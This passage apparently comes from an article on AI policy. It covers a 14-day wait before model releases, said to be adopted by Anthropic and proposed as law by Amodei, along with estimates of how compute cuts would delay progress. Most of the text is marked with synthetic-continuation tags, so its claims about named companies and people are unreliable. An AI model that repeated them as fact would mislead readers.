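Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed making the longer one a law. The longer delays depend on the generous assumption that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

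All these figures come from a model that had just been badly wrong about the pace of progress, and its makers want a much longer pause, so small effects suit their argument. The figures also cover only the timing of training and the use of AI, not the effect of halving a company's research staff or chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that giving up a large share of computing power would be a smaller setback than people expect, because each step in capability requires several times as much as the last. For example, if a company's computing power doubled every six months, losing half of it would set its supply back by six months. The full delay would be longer, because its research would also be slower from then on.
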